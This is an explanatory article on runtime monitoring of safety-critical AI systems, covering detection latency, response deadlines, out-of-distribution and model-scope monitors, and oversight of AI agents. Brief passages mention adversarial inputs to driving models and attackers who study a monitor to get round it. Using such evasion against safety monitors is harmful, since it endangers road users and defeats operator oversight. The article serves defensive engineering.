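# Real-time anomaly detection, continuous risk assessment and runtime model updating in safety-critical AI systems

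## What the three defences do and how they fit together

A safety-critical AI system is one whose mistakes can injure people or lose large sums of money. Driverless taxis are the most visible kind. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulator's figures showing that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Banks use machine-learning models to approve or refuse card payments, and trading firms use them to place orders, usually without a person checking each decision.

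Engineers test safety-critical AI systems at length before release, but in service the systems still encounter broken parts, situations nobody planned for and people who want to deceive them. Three defences deal with these problems during operation. Detection registers that something is wrong, risk assessment keeps a current estimate of how much harm may follow, and updating changes the model or the conditions in which the operator lets it run. All three work under time limits, because a correct alarm does little to protect a pedestrian if it comes too late for the car to brake.

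### What testing before release misses

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why checks before release fall short for machine-learning models. First, the models lack a specification, a written statement of what a program must do in each case, which testers use to check conventional software. A neural network learns to pick out pedestrians from examples, and because nobody wrote down the rules it follows, nobody can say exactly where it stops being reliable. Second, engineers struggle to trace why the network gave a particular answer. Third, a single camera image holds millions of numbers, and no test programme can work through every combination that a car might meet. Fourth, a network can attach high confidence to a wrong answer, which rules out the simplest safeguard, a cut-off on the model's own confidence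 score.

Most evaluation before release takes place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the changing conditions of real use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST that deals mainly with generative AI. For robots, the physical conditions also differ. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through hardware, describes laboratories that restrict the objects, task length and contact with people, while deployment brings worn sensors, slow communications, software changes and bystanders who behave oddly.

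Testing can also miss rare situations. Half a million test rides would more likely than not fail to include one that arises once in a million rides. At Waymo's September rate, such a situation would come up about three times every two months in California alone.

### Four causes of trouble

Engineers must establish what is normal for a system before anyone can detect anomalies in it. Part of this is defining the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is approved to run, such as certain roads and weather for a car, or certain markets and transaction types for a financial system. In driving, the usual term is operational design domain. An anomaly is an input, internal state, output or system behaviour that departs from what the engineers established as normal. Anomalies have four broad causes.

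A *component fault* occurs when a part breaks or degrades. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a camera whose hardware defect shifts pixels or fills the image with noise. The learned model may be working exactly as designed and still produce nonsense because its input is corrupted.

An input is unfamiliar when the sensors work but the scene is unlike the data on which engineers trained the model. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution input, although Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition of what makes data out-of-distribution. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car encountered familiar vehicles in an unfamiliar arrangement. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the neighbouring lane. According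 to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the persistent mismatch between the two vehicles' orientations led the software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly, and the car ran into it.

*Drift* is a gradual change, after deployment, in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs move away from the training data, from concept drift, in which the correct outputs for the same inputs change. Concept drift could affect a fraud model if thieves slowly learned to imitate ordinary shopping, so that more of the purchases that looked ordinary were theft. Drift like this is hard to detect because each transaction can look normal.

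In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the input to cause a failure. Ferreira and colleagues cite an attack in which a driving model misclassified black lines painted on a road as lane markings. They warn that such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too. One reason to expect this is that an attacker can study the monitor and work around it, whereas camera faults occur independently of the monitor.

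The right repair depends on the cause. A spare sensor can stand in for a broken one, but it doesn't help a model that has no category for the object in front of it. However, the cause is often unknown at first. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in systems that predict the consequences of their own actions, notes that a large gap between the predicted and observed state of the world may come from a sensor fault, a changed environment, a poor model or an attack, and that the gap alone is not enough to identify which. The immediate response therefore has to be safe under all four explanations, and diagnosis can follow.

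### From alarm to response to repair

A monitor detects anomalies by computing a signal while the AI system runs and raising an alarm when that signal crosses a threshold. The signal might be the gap between prediction and observation just described, or a measure of how far the current image is from the training images. The choice of signal largely determines what the monitor will miss.

An anomaly alarm flags unfamiliar data, but Ferreira and colleagues stress that much unfamiliar data is harmless and some familiar data is not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone. If its vision system overlooks a distant bird of an unknown breed, probably nothing happens, but if it overlooks a nearby tree, the drone may crash. Risk assessment distinguishes such cases by combining the alarm with what else is known about the situation, such as speed, distance, the people nearby or, in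 a trading system, the size of the open positions. It estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and updates the estimate as conditions change. A low risk may justify only a lower speed or a smaller limit on orders, while a high risk calls for a fallback, which is a simpler or more cautious behaviour that takes over when the main system can no longer be trusted.

Halting is not always a safe fallback. In 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, which the police attributed to a "system malfunction" without giving details (AP, 2026). No one was hurt, but some passengers sat in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, afraid to open the door because traffic was passing on both sides. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping at once can also be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or holding a load.

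An operator can update a system by changing the model, either by retraining it or fixing the software around it, or by changing its permitted use. Changing the permitted use needs no new model, so it can usually happen sooner. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, which narrowed their operating domain. Within days the company issued two recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A recall in this industry is normally a software release that doesn't require a workshop visit.

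The defences depend on each other. Alarms and interventions supply much of the data for the next version of the model, so that data needs accurate labels. Suppose a monitor hands control to the fallback because the camera and the wheel sensors disagree, and the log records only that the car completed its trip. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that retraining on such a log may present a successful rescue as ordinary driving, and so weaken the boundary that protected the car. Updating the model also affects the monitor, because a new model behaves differently from its predecessor and a threshold that engineers set for the old one may now be too loose or too tight. Wang and colleagues stress that successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe after the update.

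### Where the ideas come from

Almost all of these ideas began outside AI. The alarm threshold comes from factories. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, who worked for the Bell telephone system, plotted measurements of manufactured goods on charts with upper and lower limits, and a point outside the limits was the signal to look for a cause. Engineers who design fault-tolerant systems assume that parts will fail, and add error detection and recovery to keep failures small. Ferreira and colleagues place the monitor in this tradition, where it has also been called a "safety kernel" or "safety bag". They add that engineers keep such components simple to make them highly reliable. Intrusion detection, which developed in computer security in the 1980s, contributed profiles of normal behaviour and, above all, the expectation of a deliberate attacker.

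The most recent source is software operations. Rao and colleagues date the spread of DevOps, the practice of building automated checks into every stage of a program's life, to about 2008, with a version for machine learning, MLOps, following later. The older tools mostly tracked response times, availability and error rates. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) describes machine learning monitoring as also covering changes in the data, decline in the model's quality and harmful outcomes. A fraud model can answer every request on time and without error messages while missing more fraud each week.

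### Three timescales

Sinha and colleagues divide the problem by timescale into single decisions in real time, longer episodes of operation, and the cycle in which engineers collect data, retrain and redeploy. For cars and markets, these last roughly milliseconds to seconds, minutes to hours, and days to weeks.

Within a single decision, there is time only for automatic detection and an automatic fallback, not for a person to intervene or retrain the model. Sinha and colleagues note that at high speed, missing one object in one image can make a collision unavoidable.

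Over a session, meaning a trip or a trading day, errors stop being independent. Engineers train a vision model on shuffled images from many trips and many kinds of weather, but a car on one trip usually meets one kind of weather. If fog degrades the model, it does so in image after image. A monitor that checks each image alone may classify every miss as tolerable and overlook the run of misses, which is the real warning. A continuous risk estimate is useful here because it can accumulate weak evidence over minutes and trigger a response before any single event looks alarming. There is also time for a remote operator or a risk manager on a trading floor to help.

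Over days to weeks, the defences apply to the fleet or the model version. Drift often becomes visible only on this timescale, and engineers have time to find a cause, write a fix, test it and release it in steps.

The Phoenix case spanned all three timescales. The first Waymo car hit the pickup because of a wrong prediction, which took seconds at most. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, which was still being towed at an angle, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Both contacts happened at low relative speed, neither car had riders aboard, and nobody was hurt. Waymo began sending out corrected software on 20 December 2023 and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Unfamiliar scenes remain a problem. In July 2026 Zoox, another robotaxi company,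 recalled 105 vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

### One timeline for all of them

Four moments determine whether a defence worked, whatever the timescale. The right-hand column illustrates them with a made-up case in which a crate falls off a lorry in front of a driverless car.

| Moment | Meaning | The falling crate |
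|---|---|---|
| Onset | The anomaly or hazard begins | The crate leaves the lorry |
| Alarm | The first alarm on which a system or person can act | The monitor flags an obstacle and triggers braking |
| Response takes effect | The fallback, stop or human takeover starts to change the outcome | The brakes bite |
| Response deadline | After this, no response can prevent the harm | The remaining distance only just allows a stop |

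Detection latency is the time from onset to alarm. Intervention latency is the time from alarm until the response takes effect. Both definitions follow the convention in *Towards Safe World Models*. With $L_d$ and $L_i$ for the two latencies and $D$ for the response deadline, counted from onset, a defence can prevent the harm only if

$$L_d + L_i \le D.$$

Suppose the car's brakes must engage within 1.5 seconds to avoid the crate. If the alarm comes after 0.6 seconds and the brakes engage 0.5 seconds later, there are 0.4 seconds to spare. But if engineers make the monitor wait for more images to reduce false alarms, the alarm might come after 1.1 seconds. The brakes would then engage at 1.6 seconds, and the car would hit the crate even though the alarm was correct and the brakes worked.

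The details of the convention rule out some measurements that would make a defence look faster than it is. Wang and colleagues start timing at the onset of the hazard, as established by an outside source such as video or a later investigation. Otherwise, a monitor that missed the first two seconds of a hazard would seem to have reacted instantly. The alarm has to be actionable, so a log entry that someone reads the next morning does not count. The response counts only once it takes effect, which is later than when the command is given. If a trading firm switches off its model at noon, it still has the orders that the model sent a second earlier.

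*Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026), a study of models inside mobile networks, uses a related quantity, the intervention window, which opens after onset, when a deviation becomes detectable. Until then, the signal shows no detectable change, so a better threshold on the same signal cannot shorten the delay, though a different signal might. The study also divides the loop into observation, decision, command and actuation. The first two stages contribute to detection latency and the last two to intervention latency.

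Whether a defence acts in time depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. In Phoenix, there were at least several minutes in which to prevent the second car's collision, starting when the first car touched the pickup. A warning to nearby cars might have arrived in that time, but the software fix only began to go out nine days later. That fix may still have arrived weeks before the fleet next encountered a badly towed vehicle.

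## Working out how much time there is before harm becomes irreversible

Engineers can usually find two of the three terms in the timing condition, $L_d + L_i \le D$, in advance. The situation largely fixes the response deadline $D$, through speed and distance on a road or the release time of a payment, and tests show the intervention latency $L_i$. Subtracting the latency from the deadline gives the time left for detection:

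$$L_d \le D - L_i.$$

The right-hand side is the detection budget. If it is zero or negative, no monitor can prevent the harm, so engineers have to speed up the response, make the system operate more cautiously or stop the hazard from arising. They therefore need a figure for $D$ before they choose a monitor.

### When a part breaks

The car industry's standard for broken parts, ISO 26262, calls the deadline the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard's definition as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the accompanying rule that the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than this interval. This is the same timing condition with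 a slightly earlier deadline, because a hazardous event, such as a car veering out of its lane, does not always end in a crash.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for a BMW system with two channels, each able to drive the car. When something fails, the switching logic has 200 milliseconds to activate a working fallback. If a diagnostic check ran every 100 milliseconds, a fault just after one check could go unnoticed for almost half that time. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2023) tells designers to match the frequency of periodic checks to the time available. For a collision caused by leaving the planned path in normal operation, the BMW table gives an interval of zero, which leaves no time for detection, so the design itself must rule the failure out.

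Determining the interval is harder than using it. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticises the standard for requiring engineers to identify the interval and divide it up while giving very little guidance on how. Engineers can record exactly when a fault began, but Jones and colleagues report that engineers rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event began. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. They inject a fault, time how long the score takes to cross a chosen threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a hazard could develop faster in an untested situation than in any of the tests.

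The same intervals can describe an attack. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) measures time from the start of the attack. One step of the reaction, rearranging the software that runs in the car, took up to 1,710 milliseconds. That could be quick enough to protect stored data, but it is more than eight times the time the BMW system allows for switching to its fallback.

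ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctions but excludes a system's nominal performance, which leaves a larger gap for AI. If a neural network overlooks a pedestrian while all its hardware and code work as designed, there is no fault from which to start measuring the time available. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of supervised road tests that attributed 14% of the disengagements studied to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a function that a particular situation exposes. For these insufficiencies, engineers have to work out the deadline from the motion of the car and whatever is in its way.

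### When no action can avoid the collision

An inevitable collision state is one from which a robot will eventually collide whatever it does next. Fraichard and Asama introduced the idea in *Inevitable Collision States* in 2004. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a wall at 100 km/h, which can no longer avoid the wall by braking or steering. The response deadline for a collision is the last moment before the vehicle enters such a state.

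A vehicle that can only brake in a straight line needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop from speed $v$ at maximum deceleration $a$, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, shows that this distance is too short if the obstacle is approaching. If the obstacle keeps coming at speed $v_b$, the vehicle has to stop and then reverse until it matches that speed, which raises the required distance to $(v+v_b)^2/2a$. He also warns against looking only a fixed time ahead, because a planner that checks only the next two seconds can accept a path that leads to an unavoidable crash in the third.

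Real roads are more complicated, because cars can swerve and other people react. LaValle notes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether harm is already unavoidable from a given state, so engineers approximate. Hanselaar and colleagues do this while the car is driving. Their design runs several different driving systems in parallel and repeatedly computes a "last safe intervention time", or how long the car can follow its current plan before it must begin an emergency manoeuvre. If enough time remains, the car can wait for a false detection to be corrected. But the computation covers only objects that at least one of the systems has detected, and Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that a very late detection can leave no safe path.

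Investigators know more after a crash because they have the recorded paths of the surrounding vehicles. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) uses these paths to test whether the car still had any evasive path at a given moment. The method assumes that the other vehicles would have moved the same way whatever the car did, which is reasonable over a second or two. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a cruder rule for simulated collisions. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before impact, the car had five metres of room to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance plus 1.5 metres. In one set-up, about 40% of collisions were avoidable by this rule when the simulator's built-in autopilot was driving, and 84% when a learned controller was.

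### A braking car, worked through

Suppose a car travels at 18 m/s (65 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs $18^2/(2 \times 6) = 27$ metres to stop. If a stationary hazard becomes visible 45 metres ahead, the car can cover 18 metres before the brakes must bite, which takes 1.0 second. If computation and the brakes take 0.3 seconds, 0.7 seconds remain for detection. In general, for a hazard first visible at distance $s$,

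$$D = \frac{s}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

A higher speed shrinks the deadline twice over, because the car reaches the hazard sooner and also needs more room to stop.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Response deadline | Left for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 18.8 m | 1.75 s | 1.45 s |
| 18 m/s (65 km/h) | 27.0 m | 1.00 s | 0.70 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 0.58 s | 0.28 s |
| 22 m/s (79 km/h) | 40.3 m | 0.21 s | none |

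The time budget falls to zero at about 21.5 m/s, only a fifth faster than the original speed. Above that speed, even a monitor that raised its alarm as soon as the hazard came into view would be too late. Above about 23 m/s, a car that can only brake is in an inevitable collision state from the moment the hazard appears.

Slowing down in advance increases the detection budget. Where parked vans hide the pavement, driving the next 100 metres at 15 m/s instead of 18 m/s adds 1.1 seconds of travel time and more than doubles the budget. A continuous risk estimate is useful in practice because it can prompt the system to slow down before there is any hazard to detect.

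Each number in the example can change during a trip. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) stresses that weather alters stopping distance by changing road friction. If a wet surface cut deceleration to 4 m/s², the car would need 40.5 metres to stop from 18 m/s, and the deadline would fall to 0.25 seconds, which is shorter than the response time. If a cyclist were riding towards the car at a steady 5 m/s, Fraichard's formula would put the distance needed at 44 of the 45 metres.

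The 0.3 seconds is a realistic order of magnitude. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) measured 277 milliseconds of end-to-end latency in the software of a driverless student racing car, part of which would count here as detection, and cites 600 to 700 milliseconds as typical for human drivers. However, a safety budget can't rely on typical figures. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that designing for the average case is unsafe, and that the total delay from sensor to actuator needs its own limit even when every component meets its deadline. The worst case can be much longer than the typical delay. In the wireless emergency stop for a humanoid robot described in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the radio link takes 30 to 39 milliseconds, but the budget also has to include up to 192 milliseconds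 for a watchdog timer that catches lost messages.

Detection latency also varies. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) counts detection as complete only at the first valid detection with sufficient confidence. How long this takes depends on the model and the computer running it, and the car keeps moving during that time.

### What a late alarm is still worth

There is a last moment at which braking can prevent a collision, but braking soon after it still makes the impact less severe. If the brakes take effect $\delta$ seconds after the deadline, the car in the example hits the hazard at $\sqrt{2av\delta}$. A delay of 0.1 seconds results in an impact at 4.6 m/s (17 km/h), and a delay of 0.3 seconds in one at 8 m/s (29 km/h). The second is a serious crash for a pedestrian, though it has only a fifth of the energy of an impact at the full 18 m/s. For aircraft, acting late may not help at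 all. The collision-avoidance controller in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) issues no command to climb or descend in the final moments before an imminent collision, because either would be futile.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, measured how well six current driving models avoid a collision or reduce its speed. They inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera scenes, 0.5 to 2 seconds ahead on the path the vehicle had actually driven, with the vehicle travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. The models hit the inserted object in most cases. In some samples even braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision, but excluding those samples barely changed how much the models' reactions improved safety. When they hit the object, four of the six models lowered the average contact speed by less than 2 km/h, and the best lowered it by about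 10 km/h. The two models that write out their reasoning recognised inserted pedestrians as hazards but mostly failed to act, and earlier detection would not have helped in those cases.

Some harm grows for as long as the fault continues. Suppose a faulty trading program loses $20,000 a second. The loss has no point of no return, so the firm has to set a deadline by deciding how much it can afford to lose. If the limit is $1 million, the deadline is 50 seconds. If the alarm comes after 60 seconds and the shutdown takes another 15, the firm misses the deadline and loses $1.5 million. If nobody had noticed for ten minutes, the loss would have been $12 million. A late alarm therefore keeps most of its value, because each second saved after the deadline still prevents a $20,000 loss. If the program is also building up a position that it will have to sell at a bad price, each further second may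 cost more than the one before.

In a fleet of cars, sudden harm can become growing harm, because a software defect shared by every vehicle keeps causing crashes until the operator restricts or repairs the fleet. Each crash has its own last moment when it can be prevented, so an alarm that comes too late for the first car, as in Phoenix, can still protect the others.

Other harm remains reversible for a while. A bank that holds a suspicious payment for an hour before releasing it can cancel it at any point in that hour, so an alarm after 50 minutes is as useful as one after five seconds, provided the cancellation takes less than ten minutes. The bank could therefore spend most of the hour gathering evidence to avoid a false alarm, which a braking car can't do. Once the bank releases the payment, an alarm immediately becomes much less useful, because recovering the money depends on other institutions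 and on whether the recipient has already moved it.

### Deciding which AI agents need real-time monitoring

The same question arises for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software tools instead of only producing text. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, uses three factors to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. *Stakes* are how serious a failure would be, so an agent that can alter critical code ranks above one that schedules meetings. *Reversibility* is how easily someone can correct the failure. *Affordances* are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as keeping a memory between sessions or choosing and combining its own tools. High stakes, irreversible actions and broad affordances all strengthen the case for monitoring that can halt the agent or alert a person.

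The factors are sensible for ranking agents, but the published table of examples sorts actions into only two groups, irreversible and reversible. It lists starting a financial transaction, deleting data and sending a message as irreversible. It lists working in an isolated test environment as reversible, along with acting through outside services "with conditional reversibility", although the condition may not hold when the action needs to be reversed.

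The labels can mislead partly because some actions are reversible only for a limited time. The held payment can be reversed for only an hour. Deleted records can be recovered for as long as a backup exists, so the same deletion can be harmless at one company and permanent at another. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) describes logs, backups and even a second agent as ways to undo an agent's error, but someone has to set these up beforehand. Calling an action reversible is also a mistake if nobody will notice the error in time. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, warns that people may take hours or days to notice what an agent has done. An action that can be undone for only an hour is then irreversible in practice, unless an automatic monitor catches it. Such monitors are not yet widespread, and Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents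 at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, judge that no mature infrastructure exists for the number and complexity of agents that companies are deploying.

The labels also leave out who bears the cost. If an agent pays a fraudster and the bank refunds the customer, the customer's loss is reversed, but the bank has lost the money and the fraudster still has it. An operator who looked only at the customer's account would conclude that monitoring mattered little.

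Partnership on AI defines reversibility by how easily an action can be undone, which allows for degrees, and it presents the table as illustrative. Someone building a monitor needs more detail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that every monitored condition have a required response and a deadline, and the same could be specified for each of an agent's actions. For a transfer of $10,000, the entry might state that the bank can cancel it free of charge for 60 minutes, that recovery afterwards needs the recipient's consent, and that the bank bears any unrecovered loss. If cancellation takes five minutes, the monitor has 55 minutes to flag the transfer.

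## Choosing what to monitor

Once engineers know the detection budget, they can look for a signal that would reveal the hazard in time. Signals close to the cause, such as the weather around a car, usually leave more time to respond. However, they are weaker evidence that a response is needed than signals close to the harm, such as a shrinking predicted distance between the car and the nearest wall.

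### Operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of the operating domain. A driverless car might check its location and the rainfall, and a payment system might check the currency and the merchant's country. Most of these monitors apply fixed rules to sensor readings, so engineers can verify and certify them (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). They don't need the AI model's output, so they can raise an alarm before the model has processed the input.

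A monitor that checks only whether a system is operating in approved conditions misses any failure that occurs in those conditions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a sign detector built for European roads. A check on the car's location would guard against errors on Chinese signs, which are outside the detector's operating domain, but not on rare European signs, which are inside it. The model may fail to learn a rare sign because the training images include too few examples, or because the engineers picked the training settings that gave the best overall score.

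Monitors also miss conditions that no sensor measures. Dario and colleagues studied a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Its operating domain requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, but their data included nothing about the weather, so their monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angle.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection monitors a score of how much an input differs from the training data, and methods vary in how they compute this score.

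The monitors that need the least computation use simple statistics of the input, such as the brightness of an image. These can reveal a failing camera or a dark scene, but they miss a strange object in ordinary light. Monitors that use reconstruction error take more computation because they run a second network, which engineers train to compress and rebuild normal inputs. The score is the difference between the input and the rebuilt copy, since the network should rebuild unfamiliar content badly.

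Other methods reuse numbers that the monitored model has already computed, so they add little delay. An image classifier turns each image $x$ into a list of features $e(x)$ before it chooses a label. Engineers can record the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data, along with their spread $\Sigma$, and measure how far a new image lies from the nearest class:

$$s(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

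The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. It works well for inputs that are very different from the training data and poorly for similar ones, according to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). A simpler score is the model's confidence in its chosen label, with low confidence triggering the alarm. This score misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence, but it remains competitive with newer methods on standard tests.

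Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot fully fix these methods. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training did not require the classifier to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for the two overlapped. In larger models, even a detector trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not separate the harder cases cleanly. Confidence scores have the same problem because the model computes them from the same features. They also cause false alarms on ordinary images that are ambiguous.

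### Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

A model can often make correct predictions outside its training set if only the conditions have changed, but not if the input belongs to a class for which it has no label. These methods commonly assume that no prediction outside the training set can be correct (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test images until a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one.

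Models also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Guérin and colleagues therefore define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and propose judging monitors by how well they detect inputs outside that scope. To measure how much this differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using labels that recorded which images were unfamiliar. They tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. It did worse on altered images and deliberate attacks. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether the task was to detect unfamiliar images or errors, so a builder who chooses by published out-of-distribution scores may pick the wrong one.

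A wrong output may not cause harm, and a whole system can stay safe in conditions that are new to it. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network in simulation to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the cart's movements became very unlike those in training while the pole stayed safely upright. An alarm based on unfamiliarity would have stopped a working system in those settings. The network did tend to fail under stronger gravity, so unfamiliarity was still a reason for caution, even though it was a poor measure of danger.

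### The model's internal states and outputs

A monitor can also look for signs that the model is malfunctioning. One method records the range of values that each neuron in a chosen layer produces on the training data, and raises an alarm if a new input pushes any neuron outside its range. Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out the training images that the model gets wrong, because they widen the ranges. One of their classifiers misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images. Across their experiments, leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

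Internal states can also reveal objects that the model has overlooked, which leave no trace in its output. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) describe a monitor for laser-based object detection that found missed objects more reliably from the network's early layers than from its last one. They warn that inspecting internal states often takes a lot of computation, although a range check is quick.

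Output monitors check for implausible results, such as a car that vanishes between two images or changes into a bicycle. They don't need access to the network's internals, but they can't run until it has produced its output. Comparing results over time also requires a second image, which adds at least a tenth of a second to detection latency at ten images a second. Output monitors miss mistakes that stay the same from image to image, such as labelling a lorry as open sky every time.

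### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues tested how much such monitors add to one another. They discarded the 36% of 12,212 synthetic landing images that fell outside the operating domain. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 of the remaining images, showing 22 runways, and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 new runways. They counted the detector's output as wrong if it missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two covered together.

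They built one monitor of each class:

- The *operating-domain monitor* checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal approach.
- The *out-of-distribution monitor* measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejected images with a value in the extreme tails of the training data.
- The *out-of-model-scope monitor* checked values from the detector's last layer before the output against the ranges recorded for correct detections.

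For each monitor, they measured the wrong outputs it rejected ("safety gain"), the wrong outputs it let through ("residual hazard") and the correct outputs it rejected ("availability cost"). The figures below are percentages of all test images.

| Monitors in use | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, let through | Correct, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
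| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Operating domain + out-of-distribution | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| Operating domain + out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Out-of-distribution + out-of-model-scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of the detector's errors, and together they caught 48%. That is close to the 51% expected if they caught errors independently, so the monitors complemented each other.

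However, the three monitors together rejected 41% of the images. They caught wrong outputs on 9.7% of all images, while rejecting 41% at random would have caught them on 8.2%. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance, since 38% of the images it rejected had wrong outputs, against 20% in the whole test set. For the other two the figure was about 22%. An operating-domain monitor is partly a precaution, because nobody has shown that the system is safe outside the approved conditions. But the monitors rejected nearly a third of all images even though the outputs were correct, and a pilot who loses the system that often when it is working may stop using it. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

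A second experiment reversed the ranking. Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The operating-domain monitor could not detect the damage because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every one of them, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that the damage disturbs both the detector and a monitor that depends on the detector's internal values.

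The out-of-distribution monitor had weaknesses too. Under the mildest noise it rejected 99.8% of images, although the detector was still right on 68% of them. Under medium frosted blur it caught only 16% of the errors, presumably because that blur changed the monitor's four image properties too little.

### Disagreement between sensors or models

If a camera network reports an empty road and a laser scanner reports an obstacle, at least one is wrong, and a monitor can raise an alarm without knowing which. A monitor can also compare several outputs from one camera. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a system that compares the edges in an image with the edges in the outputs of two networks, one that estimates distance and one that labels each part of the scene. An attack that distorts one of these without changing the others to match makes the edges disagree.

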